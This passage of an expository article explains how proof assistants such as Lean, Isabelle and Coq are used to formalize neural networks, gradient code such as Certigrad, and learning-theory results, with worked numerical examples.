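# Machine-checked formalizations of neural networks and learning theory

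## Proof assistants, neural networks and the kinds of theorem that connect them

Machine-checked formalization means writing definitions and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. The programs that do the checking, called proof assistants, are older than modern machine learning. Isabelle, one of the three discussed here, dates from 1986. Since 2016 researchers have used proof assistants on neural networks and on learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new ones. Part of the motive is practical. Selsam, Liang and Dill observed in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) that a mistake in training code may have no visible effect except to make learning stall. Noisy data or a badly chosen model can have the same effect, so a programmer who sees poor results may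 never suspect the code.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for building proofs. The work on neural networks uses Isabelle, Lean and Coq. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Coq's developers finished renaming it Rocq with version 9.0 of the Rocq Prover (2025). Isabelle supports several logics, but nearly everyone uses it with higher-order logic, hence the name Isabelle/HOL. That logic is simpler and less expressive than those of Lean and Coq.

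In Lean and Coq every expression, including a function, has a type. The number 3, for example, has the type of natural numbers. A statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. A proof of "if p, then if q, then p" is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. Lean checks the proof by checking that this function has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does return one. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Propositions and Proofs* develops all of ordinary logic this way. Isabelle checks proofs differently. It represents a theorem as a piece of data that only the system's basic rules of inference can create.

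Most people don't write such proofs out in full. They give commands, called tactics, that transform the goal still to be proved into simpler goals, and the tactics assemble the full proof in the background. The kernel, a small program at the core of the assistant, then checks the result. Because of this check, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, not a false theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference.

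Selsam and colleagues show what happens to a mistake. Their example is softplus, the function log(1 + eˣ), and a short program g that should compute its derivative. The programmer has written g(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ). The specification, meaning the formal statement of what the program must do, is that g(x) equals the derivative of softplus at x, for every x. The user unfolds the definitions and calls a tactic that works out derivatives by the standard rules. Lean then displays what is left to prove:

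1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

At x = 1 the left side is about 0.27 and the right side about 0.73, so no proof that they are equal exists. The right side is the formula the program should have contained. Once the programmer corrects g, the same proof commands succeed. A test at x = 0 would have missed the error, since both sides equal one half there.

A user who is stuck can type `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Lean then closes the goal and prints a warning for that theorem, but not for later theorems that rely on it. Those still get the double check mark that the editor shows beside finished proofs. A reader can find the gap by running `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved assumption a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and reports any use of `sorry`.

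An axiom is a statement that a formal development assumes without proof. Lean comes with three standard axioms, which state that propositions implying each other are equal, that one can pick an element from any non-empty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient. Users may add others, but Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. A single axiom that contradicts the others makes every statement provable. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* derives 2 = 5 from such an axiom in one line.

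Selsam and colleagues point out that omitting a single precondition can make an axiom false. For example, the derivative of f + g is the derivative of f plus the derivative of g wherever both functions have derivatives. Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, assigns the derivative 0 to a function at any point where it has none. Suppose f(x) = |x| and g(x) = x − |x|. Neither has a derivative at 0, so Mathlib assigns both the derivative 0 there, but their sum is x, whose derivative is 1. Anyone who assumed the sum rule as an axiom without its precondition could therefore prove that 1 = 0.

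Users must also trust the kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. The bug allowed a proof of any statement, though according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), triggering it took a malicious program. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to trigger such a bug. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account that they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a bug report.

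A more ordinary risk is a correct proof of the wrong statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a theorem has a proof, but not that the theorem means what its author intended. For example, someone trying to bound a network's error on new data might mistakenly define that error over the training data. The proof would be valid but would not bound the error on new data, so people still have to read the definitions.

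Shared libraries reduce that burden, because many users have already read and used the definitions in them. They also save work, since theorems about learning need calculus, linear algebra and probability. In 2017, Selsam and colleagues had to write their own mathematics library before they could state their main result. Mathlib has grown a great deal since then. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, and 770 contributors. Twenty-eight maintainers decide what goes in and keep it a single coherent library.

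Isabelle's users have the Archive of Formal Proofs, a refereed collection organized like a journal. As of 2025 it held 929 articles with about 300,000 lemmas, according to Eberl's *The Archive of Formal Proofs*. Its editors keep every entry working as Isabelle changes. They give authors much more freedom than Mathlib's maintainers do, and most entries are not used by any other entry. Eberl, who is one of the editors, says they lack the time and expertise to guarantee that an entry formalizes what its authors say it does.

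### Networks, training and error

A feedforward network sends its input through a series of layers, with no loops. With two layers it can be the function

f(x) = W₂ · relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is a list of d numbers, W₁ is a table of weights with m rows and d columns, b₁ is a list of m biases, and relu replaces every negative number in a list with 0. W₂ and b₂ are the weights and biases of the second layer, and θ stands for all the weights and biases together. Entry i of W₁x + b₁ is bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for defining and running networks inside Lean, defines a linear layer by exactly this formula.

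A very small network is enough to follow the rest. It takes a single number x and computes f(x) = a · max(0, x) + c · max(0, −x). With a = c = 1, f(x) is the absolute value of x.

To train a network one needs examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit them. The squared loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the derivatives of L with respect to each weight and bias. A gradient step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where the positive number η is the step size. Training repeats this step many times, usually on a new batch of examples each time.

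Suppose the small network has a = 1 and the only example is x = 2, y = 6. The output is 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16, and its derivative with respect to a is 2 · (2 − 6) · 2 = −16. A step with η = 0.05 moves a to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, which lowers the loss to 5.76. A step with η = 0.5 uses the same correct gradient but raises the loss to 144, because it moves a to 9 and the output to 18.

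The function max(0, x) has no derivative at 0, so the loss may have no gradient for some values of θ. Programmers usually ignore this, but someone writing a formal proof has to exclude those points or specify what the code should return there.

Training reduces the loss, but users mostly care about mistakes. Let the labels y be +1 or −1, and let the network's prediction h(x) be +1 when f(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. The training error of h is the share of the n training examples with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ. Learning theory assumes a distribution D over examples and usually takes the training examples to be independent draws from D (i.i.d.). The true error is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh example (x, y) drawn from D.

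Anyone with the data can compute the training error, but not the true error directly, because D is unknown. The two can differ greatly. For example, a rule that stores every training example with its label and answers −1 to any other input has a training error of 0. If inputs never repeat and half of all labels are +1, its true error is one half, the same as random guessing.

### Four kinds of theorem

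Formal results about networks and learning differ most in what they cover. The narrowest are theorems about one fixed network, with every weight given. A typical one states that the network assigns the same label to every input within some distance of a given input. For the small network with a = c = 1, a simple theorem is that every x between −1 and 1 yields an output between 0 and 1. Such theorems cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do, but the user has to prove them again after retraining.

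Automatic solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou also handle questions about a single trained network. They turn each question into a set of constraints and search for an answer. In a proof assistant, a person or an AI system has to supply the proof, and the kernel checks each step, but the theorem can cover all networks of some design, every training run, or every distribution of data.

Other theorems are about the code that computes gradients. They state that for every network the code can handle, and every θ, its output equals ∇L(θ). George and colleagues prove a result of this form, assuming that the derivative rule for each single operation is correct. Selsam and colleagues built a system called Certigrad, in which the loss involves random draws, and proved that the gradients it samples are correct on average. If training fails, a user with such a theorem can rule out a wrong derivative,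 but not rounding error, because the theorems concern exact real numbers. Correct gradients do not guarantee that training will succeed, as the step with η = 0.5 showed.

Whether it succeeds is a question for theorems about the training algorithm. The one-example case above has an exact theorem. Each step multiplies the gap between output and target, 2a − 6, by 1 − 8η, so from any starting value other than the solution, a = 3, the steps converge to the solution if and only if η is between 0 and 1/4. For realistic problems nobody can solve the equations like this, and the theorems instead assume something about the shape of the loss and the size of the steps. The user can then conclude that a long enough run brings the loss close to the value given in the theorem. That is still a claim about the training data, and the rule that memorizes its examples would satisfy it.

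To say anything about new data, one needs a theorem about a whole hypothesis class, the set of all functions that a learning algorithm can return. The theorem is usually that, for every distribution D, if the sample has at least a certain number of examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error of every function in the class is within ε of its training error. The number of examples depends on ε, on δ and on how rich the class is, but not on D. PAC learnability, a standard definition of when a class is learnable, has a similar requirement. The theorem has to cover every function in the class because the training data determine which one the algorithm returns, so a guarantee for one function picked in advance would not apply to it. The user can add ε to the measured training error to get an upper bound on the true error, without knowing how the training worked. The bound holds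 only while new examples keep coming from D.

These results are most useful when they can be combined. With labels of +1 and −1, every mistake adds at least 1 to the sum of squares in the loss, so the training error is never larger than the squared loss. If one theorem shows that the code computes true gradients, and another shows that gradient steps bring the loss down to 0.02, then the training error is at most 2%. If a third theorem, about the hypothesis class, limits the gap between training error and true error to 3% with probability at least 99%, then the true error is at most 5% with the same probability. The kernel will accept this argument only if all three theorems are about the same formal network, with the same loss and the same kind of numbers, or if someone proves that their definitions agree.

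## Neural networks defined in Isabelle and Coq

Every theorem about a neural network depends on a formal definition of the network. Researchers have defined networks as graphs of neurons, as lists of layers, and as lists of regions with a formula for each. MLCert, a Coq system for bounding accuracy, uses trees, while TorchLean uses tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of indices) and computation graphs. All of these can describe the same function, but each makes some proofs easier than others.

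### Graphs and lists of layers

*Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) defines feedforward networks in Isabelle and tries out the definitions on a network trained to classify digits on a dot-matrix display. Verification usually starts from a program that somebody wrote, but a trained network has no such program, so Brucker and Stell needed a formal object to take its place. Their later entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026), encodes networks in two ways.

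One encoding represents a network as a directed graph, much like textbook diagrams. Each neuron has an activation function φ, a bias b and an identifying number, and each edge has a weight. Every edge must run from a lower-numbered neuron to a higher-numbered one, which rules out cycles. The value of a neuron is φ(b + Σ wv), where the sum runs over its incoming edges, w is an edge's weight and v is the value of the neuron where the edge starts.

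In the Isabelle definition, the sum in this formula runs over a set, which holds each element only once. If two edges both contributed 0.5, a sum over the set of contributions would count 0.5 once instead of twice. The definition avoids this error by pairing each contribution with the number of the neuron it came from.

The other encoding is a list of layers, as in Google's machine learning framework TensorFlow. A dense layer has a table of weights, a list of biases and an activation function, and an activation layer has only the function. To compute the output, Isabelle passes the input through the layers in order. A list's type in Isabelle does not include its length, so a separate condition requires the sizes of adjacent layers to fit. Brucker and Stell prove that a network meeting this condition returns a result exactly when its input has the right length.

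The layer encoding has two versions. The one with ordinary lists runs faster and is recommended for proofs about a particular network. The one with vectors and matrices is better suited to proofs about networks in general. A theorem shows that both versions give the same output for every well-formed network and every input of the right length. The proof first compares the versions on each kind of layer and then proceeds by induction on the list of layers. It also has to handle differences in representation, such as a neuron's weights forming a row in the list version and a column in the matrix version. The theorem holds for numbers from any commutative ring, such as the integers or the reals, but this excludes floating-point numbers, because the result of adding three of them can depend on the order.

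Brucker and Stell also describe the graph encoding as equivalent to the layer-based encoding, for networks that both can represent. However, their general theorems about equal outputs cover only the list and matrix versions. For graphs, they prove facts about the wiring, for example that the edges generated for a dense layer connect every neuron on one side to every neuron on the other.

### Importing a trained network

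To avoid typing thousands of weights into Isabelle by hand, Brucker and Stell added a command that reads networks exported by TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow. The export consists of a text file that describes the layers and a binary file that holds the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. The command decodes both, writes each weight as an exact fraction such as 41088365/1000000000, and produces an Isabelle definition of the network in whichever encoding the user selects.

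It also proves that the imported network is well formed, and the user can choose how. By default, Isabelle evaluates the conditions by normalization. Another setting runs generated code, which is often much faster, but the proof then also relies on the code generator being set up correctly. Another inserts `sorry`, which leaves the conditions unproved.

The archive entry works through an example called Compass, a network with nine inputs, three hidden neurons, four outputs, and 46 weights and biases in total. As a graph, Compass has 20 vertices and 43 edges, because the inputs and outputs get their own vertices. One input vector, named NW, is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Written row by row in a 3 × 3 grid, its ones form an arrow pointing to the top left.

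To check the import, Brucker and Stell ran four inputs through TensorFlow and proved in Isabelle that the graph version's outputs lie within 0.0001 of TensorFlow's. They need some tolerance because Isabelle computes with exact real numbers and TensorFlow rounds. The proof is good evidence that the weights ended up in the right places, but it covers only those four inputs. Compass is also a very easy case, since all its activation functions are the identity and the whole network is therefore a single affine function (one of the form Mx + b).

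Realistic activation functions are harder to handle. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), contains an exponential, so the entry also offers a version that replaces the exponential with the first few terms of its Taylor series. The two are close near 0, but at x = 3 the version with terms up to the square gives about 0.29, while the sigmoid is about 0.95. A proof about the approximate network therefore applies to the original only if someone also bounds the difference.

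### What one can ask of a classifier

The archive entry defines several properties that a user might want to prove about a classifier. The simplest require its outputs to match test data, either within a given tolerance or only in which output is largest. Others cover inputs outside the test data.

One such property is a minimum gap: the largest output must always exceed the second largest by at least δ, so that the classification is never ambiguous. If the activation functions are continuous, no positive δ works for all real inputs unless the network always picks the same class. When one input gives class A and another gives class B, the two largest outputs must tie somewhere on the straight line between those inputs, which makes the gap 0. The user therefore has to restrict the inputs first, for instance to images whose pixels are either fully on or fully off.

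Another property requires every input within some distance of a reference input to get an output that is acceptable compared with the reference output. Brucker and Stell formalize several distances, including the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. On a dot-matrix display, a Hamming distance of 1 means one wrong dot. They prove lemmas that split a claim about up to one, two or three changed entries into separate cases. For nine inputs that are each 0 or 1, a proof for up to two changes has 46 cases: the unchanged input, 9 ways to change one entry and 36 ways to change two. The number of cases grows quickly for larger images.

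For inputs that vary continuously, one can use Lipschitz constants instead. A function has Lipschitz constant C if moving the input by a distance t moves the output by at most Ct. Brucker and Stell prove that ReLU has constant 1 and that a dense layer has constant C · D if its activation function has constant D and the square root of the sum of its squared weights is at most C. In the small network that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), each layer has two weights of size 1, which gives √2 per layer and 2 for the network. The true constant is 1, so the bound is correct but twice as large as necessary. Because the constants multiply, the excess can grow with every layer.

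Their theorem about a whole network is weaker than this calculation. It states that some Lipschitz constant exists, without giving its value, and it applies only when all layers have the same width. The widths must match because they made the size of a matrix part of its type in order to use Isabelle's library for distances, and an Isabelle list can only hold items of a single type.

### A network as a list of affine pieces

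Types in Coq can depend on numbers, so a network's type can include the sizes of its layers. Aleksandrov and Völlinger (2023) use this in *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* to make Coq reject any network in which one layer's output size differs from the next layer's input size. Like Brucker and Stell, they define a network as a list of layers, but their main result is a translation of the whole list into one function of a simple form.

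That form is a piecewise affine function. It consists of finitely many pieces, each with a region and an affine formula Mx + b that applies there. Each region is a polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of inequalities c · x ≤ d. ReLU has two pieces, with the formula 0 where x ≤ 0 and the formula x where −x ≤ 0. Both regions contain the point 0, so the definition requires a proof that the formulas agree there, which holds because both equal 0.

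A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0 would fail this test because its two formulas give different values there. The definition therefore excludes functions with jumps, as well as waves that repeat forever, which need infinitely many pieces. Aleksandrov and Völlinger accepted these limits so that their functions would work with existing solvers for verifying networks, which require finitely many inequalities of this kind.

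The translation uses two operations, concatenation and composition. Concatenation places functions side by side, which turns several single ReLUs into a ReLU layer. Composition feeds the output of one function into another. If the first function has the formula y = Mx + b on some region and the second has a piece with the inequality c · y ≤ d, substituting for y gives (cᵀM)x ≤ d − c · b, which is still linear in x. Composition makes this substitution in the second function's inequalities and formulas for every pair of pieces.

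The network for |x| is small enough to translate by hand. Its first layer sends x to the pair (x, −x). Each of the two ReLU units has two pieces, so the ReLU layer has four. The last layer adds the two results.

| First unit | Second unit | Values of x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, where x ≤ 0 | 0, where −x ≤ 0 | only x = 0 | 0 |
| x, where x ≥ 0 | 0, where −x ≤ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x |
| 0, where x ≤ 0 | −x, where −x ≥ 0 | x ≤ 0 | −x |
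| x, where x ≥ 0 | −x, where −x ≥ 0 | only x = 0 | x − x = 0 |

The second and third rows are enough to describe |x|. The other two cover a single point that these rows already include, but the translation keeps them. It also keeps regions that contain no points. With two inputs, all four pieces can be necessary. In an example from Aleksandrov and Völlinger, the units compute max(0, 2.7x₁ + 1) and max(0, x₁ + 0.01x₂ + 0.25). Each unit switches on at a line in the plane, and the two lines cross, dividing the plane into four regions.

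Each additional ReLU doubles the number of pieces, because it can be on or off for each combination of the others' states. A layer of 10 units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, and two such layers in sequence have 2²⁰, about a million. Most may be empty. For example, ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 regions, so with two inputs at least 968 of the 1,024 pieces have no area. A program that discarded them would save a lot of work, but it would need a proof that each one was redundant.

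The correctness theorem states that wherever the translated function is defined, it equals the original network's output. A translation that was defined nowhere would satisfy the theorem trivially. Aleksandrov and Völlinger point out that one must also prove that the regions cover all the network's inputs. For |x| this is easy, since every number is at least 0 or at most 0.

Once a network is divided into its linear pieces, questions about it become questions about linear inequalities. For example, to show that |x| lies between 0 and 1 whenever x lies between −1 and 1, one checks the bounds for x where x ≥ 0 and for −x where x ≤ 0. Coq's `lra` tactic can prove such inequalities automatically. Aleksandrov and Völlinger provide the translation but leave connecting it to `lra` and outside solvers for future work, so they do not use it to verify a trained network.

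### Why depth can save units

Alexander Bentkamp formalized in Isabelle a theorem that compares what deep and shallow networks of a given size can represent. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua had proved it on paper in 2016. The theorem concerns convolutional arithmetic circuits, which multiply values together instead of applying functions such as ReLU.

Such a circuit takes as input N vectors of M numbers each, where N is a power of 2. It multiplies each vector by a weight matrix and then merges vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. The deep version merges them in pairs, applying new weight matrices between rounds, until one vector is left. The shallow version merges all N vectors at once. Both versions then multiply the resulting vector by a final weight matrix.

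Let r be the smaller of M and the width of the deep circuit's first layer. The theorem states that if the shallow circuit's hidden layer has fewer than r^(N/2) units, then for almost all weights of the deep circuit, the shallow circuit cannot compute the same function with any weights. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability 0 of being among them. For N = 16 and r = 10, the shallow circuit needs at least 100 million hidden units.

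The proof uses matrix rank. For N = 2 and vectors u and v of length 2, any output of the circuit is a sum of terms Aᵢⱼuᵢvⱼ, so the coefficient matrix A determines the function. A shallow circuit with one hidden unit computes a multiple of (a · u)(b · v). Its coefficients are multiples of aᵢbⱼ, so its matrix has rank at most 1. The function u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ needs two hidden units because its coefficient matrix is the identity, which has rank 2. Most functions of this form also need two, since a 2 × 2 matrix has rank below 2 only if A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ = 0.

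For larger N the coefficients form a tensor with N indices. A shallow circuit with Z hidden units produces a sum of Z tensors, each a product of N vectors. The CP-rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, so Z must be at least the CP-rank. The CP-rank is hard to work with directly, so the proof rearranges the tensor into a matrix, where half of the indices give the row and the other half give the column. Each product of vectors becomes a matrix of rank at most 1, so the rank of the rearranged matrix is at most the CP-rank. The proof therefore only needs to show that the deep circuit's matrix almost always has rank at least r^(N/2).

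The proof uses a square part of the matrix with r^(N/2) rows. Its determinant is a polynomial in the deep circuit's weights, and the rank is large enough wherever this polynomial is nonzero. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one choice of weights where the determinant is nonzero. For N = 4 and r = 2, the deep circuit can compute the dot products of the first two vectors and of the last two, then multiply the results. The corresponding matrix is the 4 × 4 identity, with determinant 1. A shallow circuit has to expand this product and needs a hidden unit for each of the four terms.

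The original proof used one long induction over the layers of the deep circuit, and each step mixed tensors, matrices, polynomials and measure theory. Before starting in Isabelle, Bentkamp reorganized it around a single polynomial for the whole circuit. The new proof needs only two shorter inductions, one to construct the polynomial and one to show that it is not zero everywhere, and it uses measure theory only at the end. It also gives a stronger result than measure zero, because it shows that the exceptional weights all lie where one nonzero polynomial equals 0. Cohen and colleagues later found this independently.

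The stronger result matters because computers can store only finitely many numbers, and any finite set has measure zero. The original theorem therefore doesn't rule out that every choice of weights a computer can store is an exception. Knowing that the exceptions satisfy a polynomial equation lets one estimate how many weights lie close to them, but the estimate is very weak. For N = 65,536 and layers of width 100, it gives information only at a precision finer than 2^(−170,000), whereas ordinary computer arithmetic has a precision of roughly 2^(−64). The estimate is only an upper bound, so the true number of exceptions may be small, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

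The paper proof was about eight pages long. The Isabelle version is about 2,000 lines, plus about 5,000 lines of general mathematics that the libraries lacked. Part of that work came from a limitation of Isabelle's types that Brucker and Stell also met. The standard library makes the size of a matrix part of its type, but here the sizes depend on N, a variable in the theorem. So Bentkamp extended a matrix library with a single type for all sizes, which Brucker and Stell also use for their matrix version.

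The formal theorem compares only the deepest possible circuit with the shallowest, while the paper version covers any two depths. A bigger limitation is that few people use arithmetic circuits in practice. For convolutional networks with ReLU, the set of weights for which a shallow network can match a deep one does not have measure zero, so an equally strong theorem would be false.

### Approximating any continuous function

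The depth theorem is about computing exactly the same function. In practice a close approximation is usually enough, and a single hidden layer can approximate many functions closely. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) proves a version of the universal approximation theorem in Isabelle. Let f be a continuous function on an interval from a to b, and let σ be a bounded function that tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞, as the sigmoid does. Then for every ε > 0 there is a network with one hidden layer of σ units whose output differs from f by less than ε everywhere on the interval.

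The proof builds the network explicitly, following a paper proof by Costarelli and Spigler. It divides the interval into N equal parts of length h, with grid points x₁ = a up to x_(N+1) = b and one extra point x₀ = a − h. The network is

G(x) = f(a) · σ(w(x − x₀)) + Σₖ (f(xₖ) − f(xₖ₋₁)) · σ(w(x − xₖ))

where k runs from 2 to N + 1. When w is large, σ(w(x − xₖ)) is close to a step that switches from 0 to 1 at xₖ. The first term starts the network at the height f(a), and each later unit raises or lowers it by the change in f since the previous grid point. The result is a staircase that follows f. For f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1 with N = 4, the staircase at x = 0.6 has the height f(0.5) = 0.25, while the true value is 0.36. More steps would reduce the error.

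The proof has to bound two errors. The first arises because units far from x are only approximately 0 or 1, and a steeper slope w reduces it. The second is the difference between the staircase and f between grid points, which a finer grid reduces. Bryant and colleagues first set η = ε / (sup|f| + 2 sup|σ| + 2), where sup|f| is the maximum of |f| on the interval and sup|σ| is the least upper bound of |σ|. They make the grid so fine that f changes by less than η from one point to the next, and w so large that every far unit is within 1/N of its limit. The first error is then at most (1 + sup|f|)η and the second at most (1 + 2 sup|σ|)η, which add up to ε.

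The Isabelle proof is about 1,350 lines long, and about two-thirds of it bounds these two errors. Many of the lines handle special cases that a paper proof would skip. For instance, if σ is an exact step, some of the errors are 0 and a strict inequality between sums needs a separate argument. The authors also added lemmas for reasoning about limits in the usual textbook style, because Isabelle's library defines limits more abstractly.

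The formal theorem states only that some N and w exist, but the proof shows how to choose them. Bryant and colleagues work out an example by hand for a curve with three full waves on the interval from 0 to 1. For an error below 0.01, the proof's method gives N = 6,925, and so 6,926 hidden units, with a slope w of about 61,237. This N is sufficient but not necessarily the smallest possible, so a much smaller network might also work. The theorem covers only functions of one variable, so it would not apply even to Compass, which has nine inputs.

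The theorem does not show that such a network can learn f, although a remark in the paper describes f as learnable. Its construction computes the weights from the values of f at every grid point, whereas a training algorithm has only a set of examples and adjusts its initial weights in many small steps. The depth theorem does not cover training either. It holds for almost all weights, but training does not pick weights at random and could end at one of the exceptions.

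Training can miss a solution that exists, even in a network with only two weights. Let the output be v · max(0, ux), and let the only training example be x = 1, y = 1. The network fits this example when u = v = 1. If training starts from u = −1 and v = 1, however, the hidden unit outputs 0 and the squared loss is 1. The hidden unit still outputs 0 after any small change to u or v, so both derivatives of the loss are 0 and no gradient step changes the weights or reduces the loss.

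## Certigrad's proof that sampled gradients are correct

If the training code computes a wrong derivative, a network may fail to learn even when it could fit the data. Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad in Lean to rule out such mistakes, and they present it as the first machine learning system developed using machine-checked proof.

Selsam and colleagues mention a suspected bug in Theano, a machine learning library, that ordinary testing had not resolved. Theano had been in development for almost a decade when a user reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. Its developers agreed that a bug was the most likely cause only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems. When the paper was written, nobody had found the bug or worked out which models it affected.

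### Letting the proof find the program

In the softplus example, the failed proof displayed the correct derivative, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), beside the programmer's wrong one. The tactic produced the correct formula by applying the rules for logarithms, exponentials, sums and constants to softplus itself. The programmer could therefore have started the proof without writing any program and read the formula off the screen.

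The method is more useful when the algebra is longer. Suppose a program needs the average of log p(x), where p is the standard normal density and x comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The answer is −½(μ² + σ² + log 2π). Selsam and colleagues imagine a developer who derives this by hand and gets the sign of μ² wrong. A test at μ = 0 would pass, but at any other value the derivative with respect to μ would be μ instead of −μ, and training would push μ in the wrong direction. The developer might notice the error by comparing the formula with averages over random draws, but would then have to search the algebra for it, whereas in a proof assistant the developer could not get past the faulty step.

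### Losses that involve chance

Ordinary backpropagation needs a loss that is a fixed function of the weights. Some models draw random numbers as they compute, and their loss is an average over all possible draws. In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues gave a general way to describe such models as graphs with three kinds of nodes. Input nodes hold data and parameters, deterministic nodes apply a function to the values that flow into them, and stochastic nodes draw a value from a distribution that can depend on those values. In Certigrad, the leaf nodes, which feed into no other node, hold costs, and the loss is the expected value of their sum.

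A small example has one parameter θ, a stochastic node z drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost z². The loss is the expected cost, θ² + 1, and its gradient is 2θ. For a large network nobody can compute the expected cost exactly, so the program draws random values and estimates the gradient from them. The estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible draws equals the true gradient.

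Schulman and colleagues use two estimators. The score function estimator multiplies the cost by the derivative of the log of the density of z, which gives z²(z − θ) in the example. It never differentiates the cost, so it also works when the cost has jumps. The pathwise estimator writes z as θ + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 1, and differentiates the cost with respect to θ, which gives 2(θ + ε). Both estimators have mean 2θ. At θ = 1, the variance is 30 for the score function estimator and 4 for the pathwise one, so the score function estimator needs 7.5 times as many draws for the same precision.

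The algorithm of Schulman and colleagues combines both estimators in one backward pass through the graph. At deterministic nodes it applies the chain rule as usual. At a stochastic node it adds the derivative of the log density multiplied by the sum of all the costs that the node influences. They proved on paper that the result is unbiased. Selsam and colleagues implemented stochastic backpropagation in Lean, as a function called bprop, and set out to prove the same thing there. Their specification is that for every graph g and every θ,

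E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)]

Here X stands for the values at all the nodes, E is the average over the random draws, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The paper states this for a graph of single numbers with one parameter, but the system handles tensors of any shape and many parameters.

This line is not precise enough for Lean. On paper, ∇f(g(θ)) can mean the derivative of the composed function with respect to θ or the derivative of f at the point g(θ). If f(u) = u² and g(θ) = 3θ, then at θ = 1 the first is 18 and the second is 6. In Certigrad's notation, ∇ always takes a function and a point, so the developer has to specify which derivative is meant.

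### Distributions to reason about and to run

The specification is written in terms of expected values, which are integrals, but the program has to draw actual numbers. The developers therefore defined a single type of distributions and two functions that interpret it. The function E gives the expected value of any function f, and run takes a random number generator and returns a sample along with the updated generator. If the developers had written the mathematical distribution and the sampling code separately, they could have proved a theorem about one distribution and sampled from another.

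| Way to build a distribution | Expected value of f | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from a basic distribution with density p | ∫ p(x)f(x) dx | Call the sampler for that distribution |
| Return a fixed value v | f(v) | Return v |
| Draw x from one distribution, then draw from a second that depends on x | Average, over x, of the expected value of f under the second | Run the first, then run the second with the result |

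For the small example, a developer would compose a normal draw of z with a step that returns z². E turns this into the integral of the normal density times f(z²), and run turns it into a sampler that draws a number and squares it. Selsam and colleagues prove theorems about the expected value and execute the sampler.

The two interpretations match only if they match for the basic distributions, which is assumed without proof. A basic distribution is a density paired with a sampling procedure. If the normal sampler produced numbers with the wrong variance, every proof would still pass, but the gradients would be wrong.

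### From a program that returns zero to a fast one

Selsam and colleagues began the proof almost as soon as they had drafted the specification. Their first version of bprop returned zero. When the proof seemed to need induction on some data structure, they made the program recurse on that structure. They also worked backwards to find what a branch of the program should return whenever its return value had to have a certain average.

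The small example shows how to do this at a stochastic node. The branch must return a value whose average is the derivative of ∫ p(z)z² dz with respect to θ, where p is the density of z. Moving the derivative inside the integral gives ∫ p′(z)z² dz, where p′ is the derivative of p with respect to θ. Since p′ equals p times the derivative of log p, this integral is the average of z² times the derivative of log p. That derivative is z − θ here, so the branch should return z²(z − θ), the score function estimate.

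This first program was as simple as possible. It computed the gradient for one parameter at a time and stored no intermediate results, which can be extremely slow. For example, if each of 20 nodes multiplies the previous node's value by itself, the last node has 2²⁰ (about a million) paths back to the input. A program that follows each path separately repeats most of its work. With memoization, it stores each result for reuse and visits each node only once.

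Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that used memoization and handled all parameters together. They proved that it gives the same results as the simple one, so they did not need to repeat the argument about expected values for the more complicated code. The new code was short, but it at first contained two mistakes, one conceptual and one syntactic. The attempted proof exposed both and made it clear how to fix them.

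### Four preconditions

The specification as first written is false for some graphs, so proving it required adding conditions that exclude those graphs. The final theorem has four such conditions.

The graph must be well formed. Every node needs its own identifier, and every leaf must hold a single number so that the costs can be added up.

The required gradients must exist, meaning that some nodes, determined by the structure of the graph, must be differentiable whatever the random draws are. This generalizes a condition of Schulman and colleagues, who require differentiability only along certain paths from the parameter. For example, if z comes from a normal distribution with mean θ, the cost may be discontinuous in z, because θ affects only the probability of each z, which changes smoothly.

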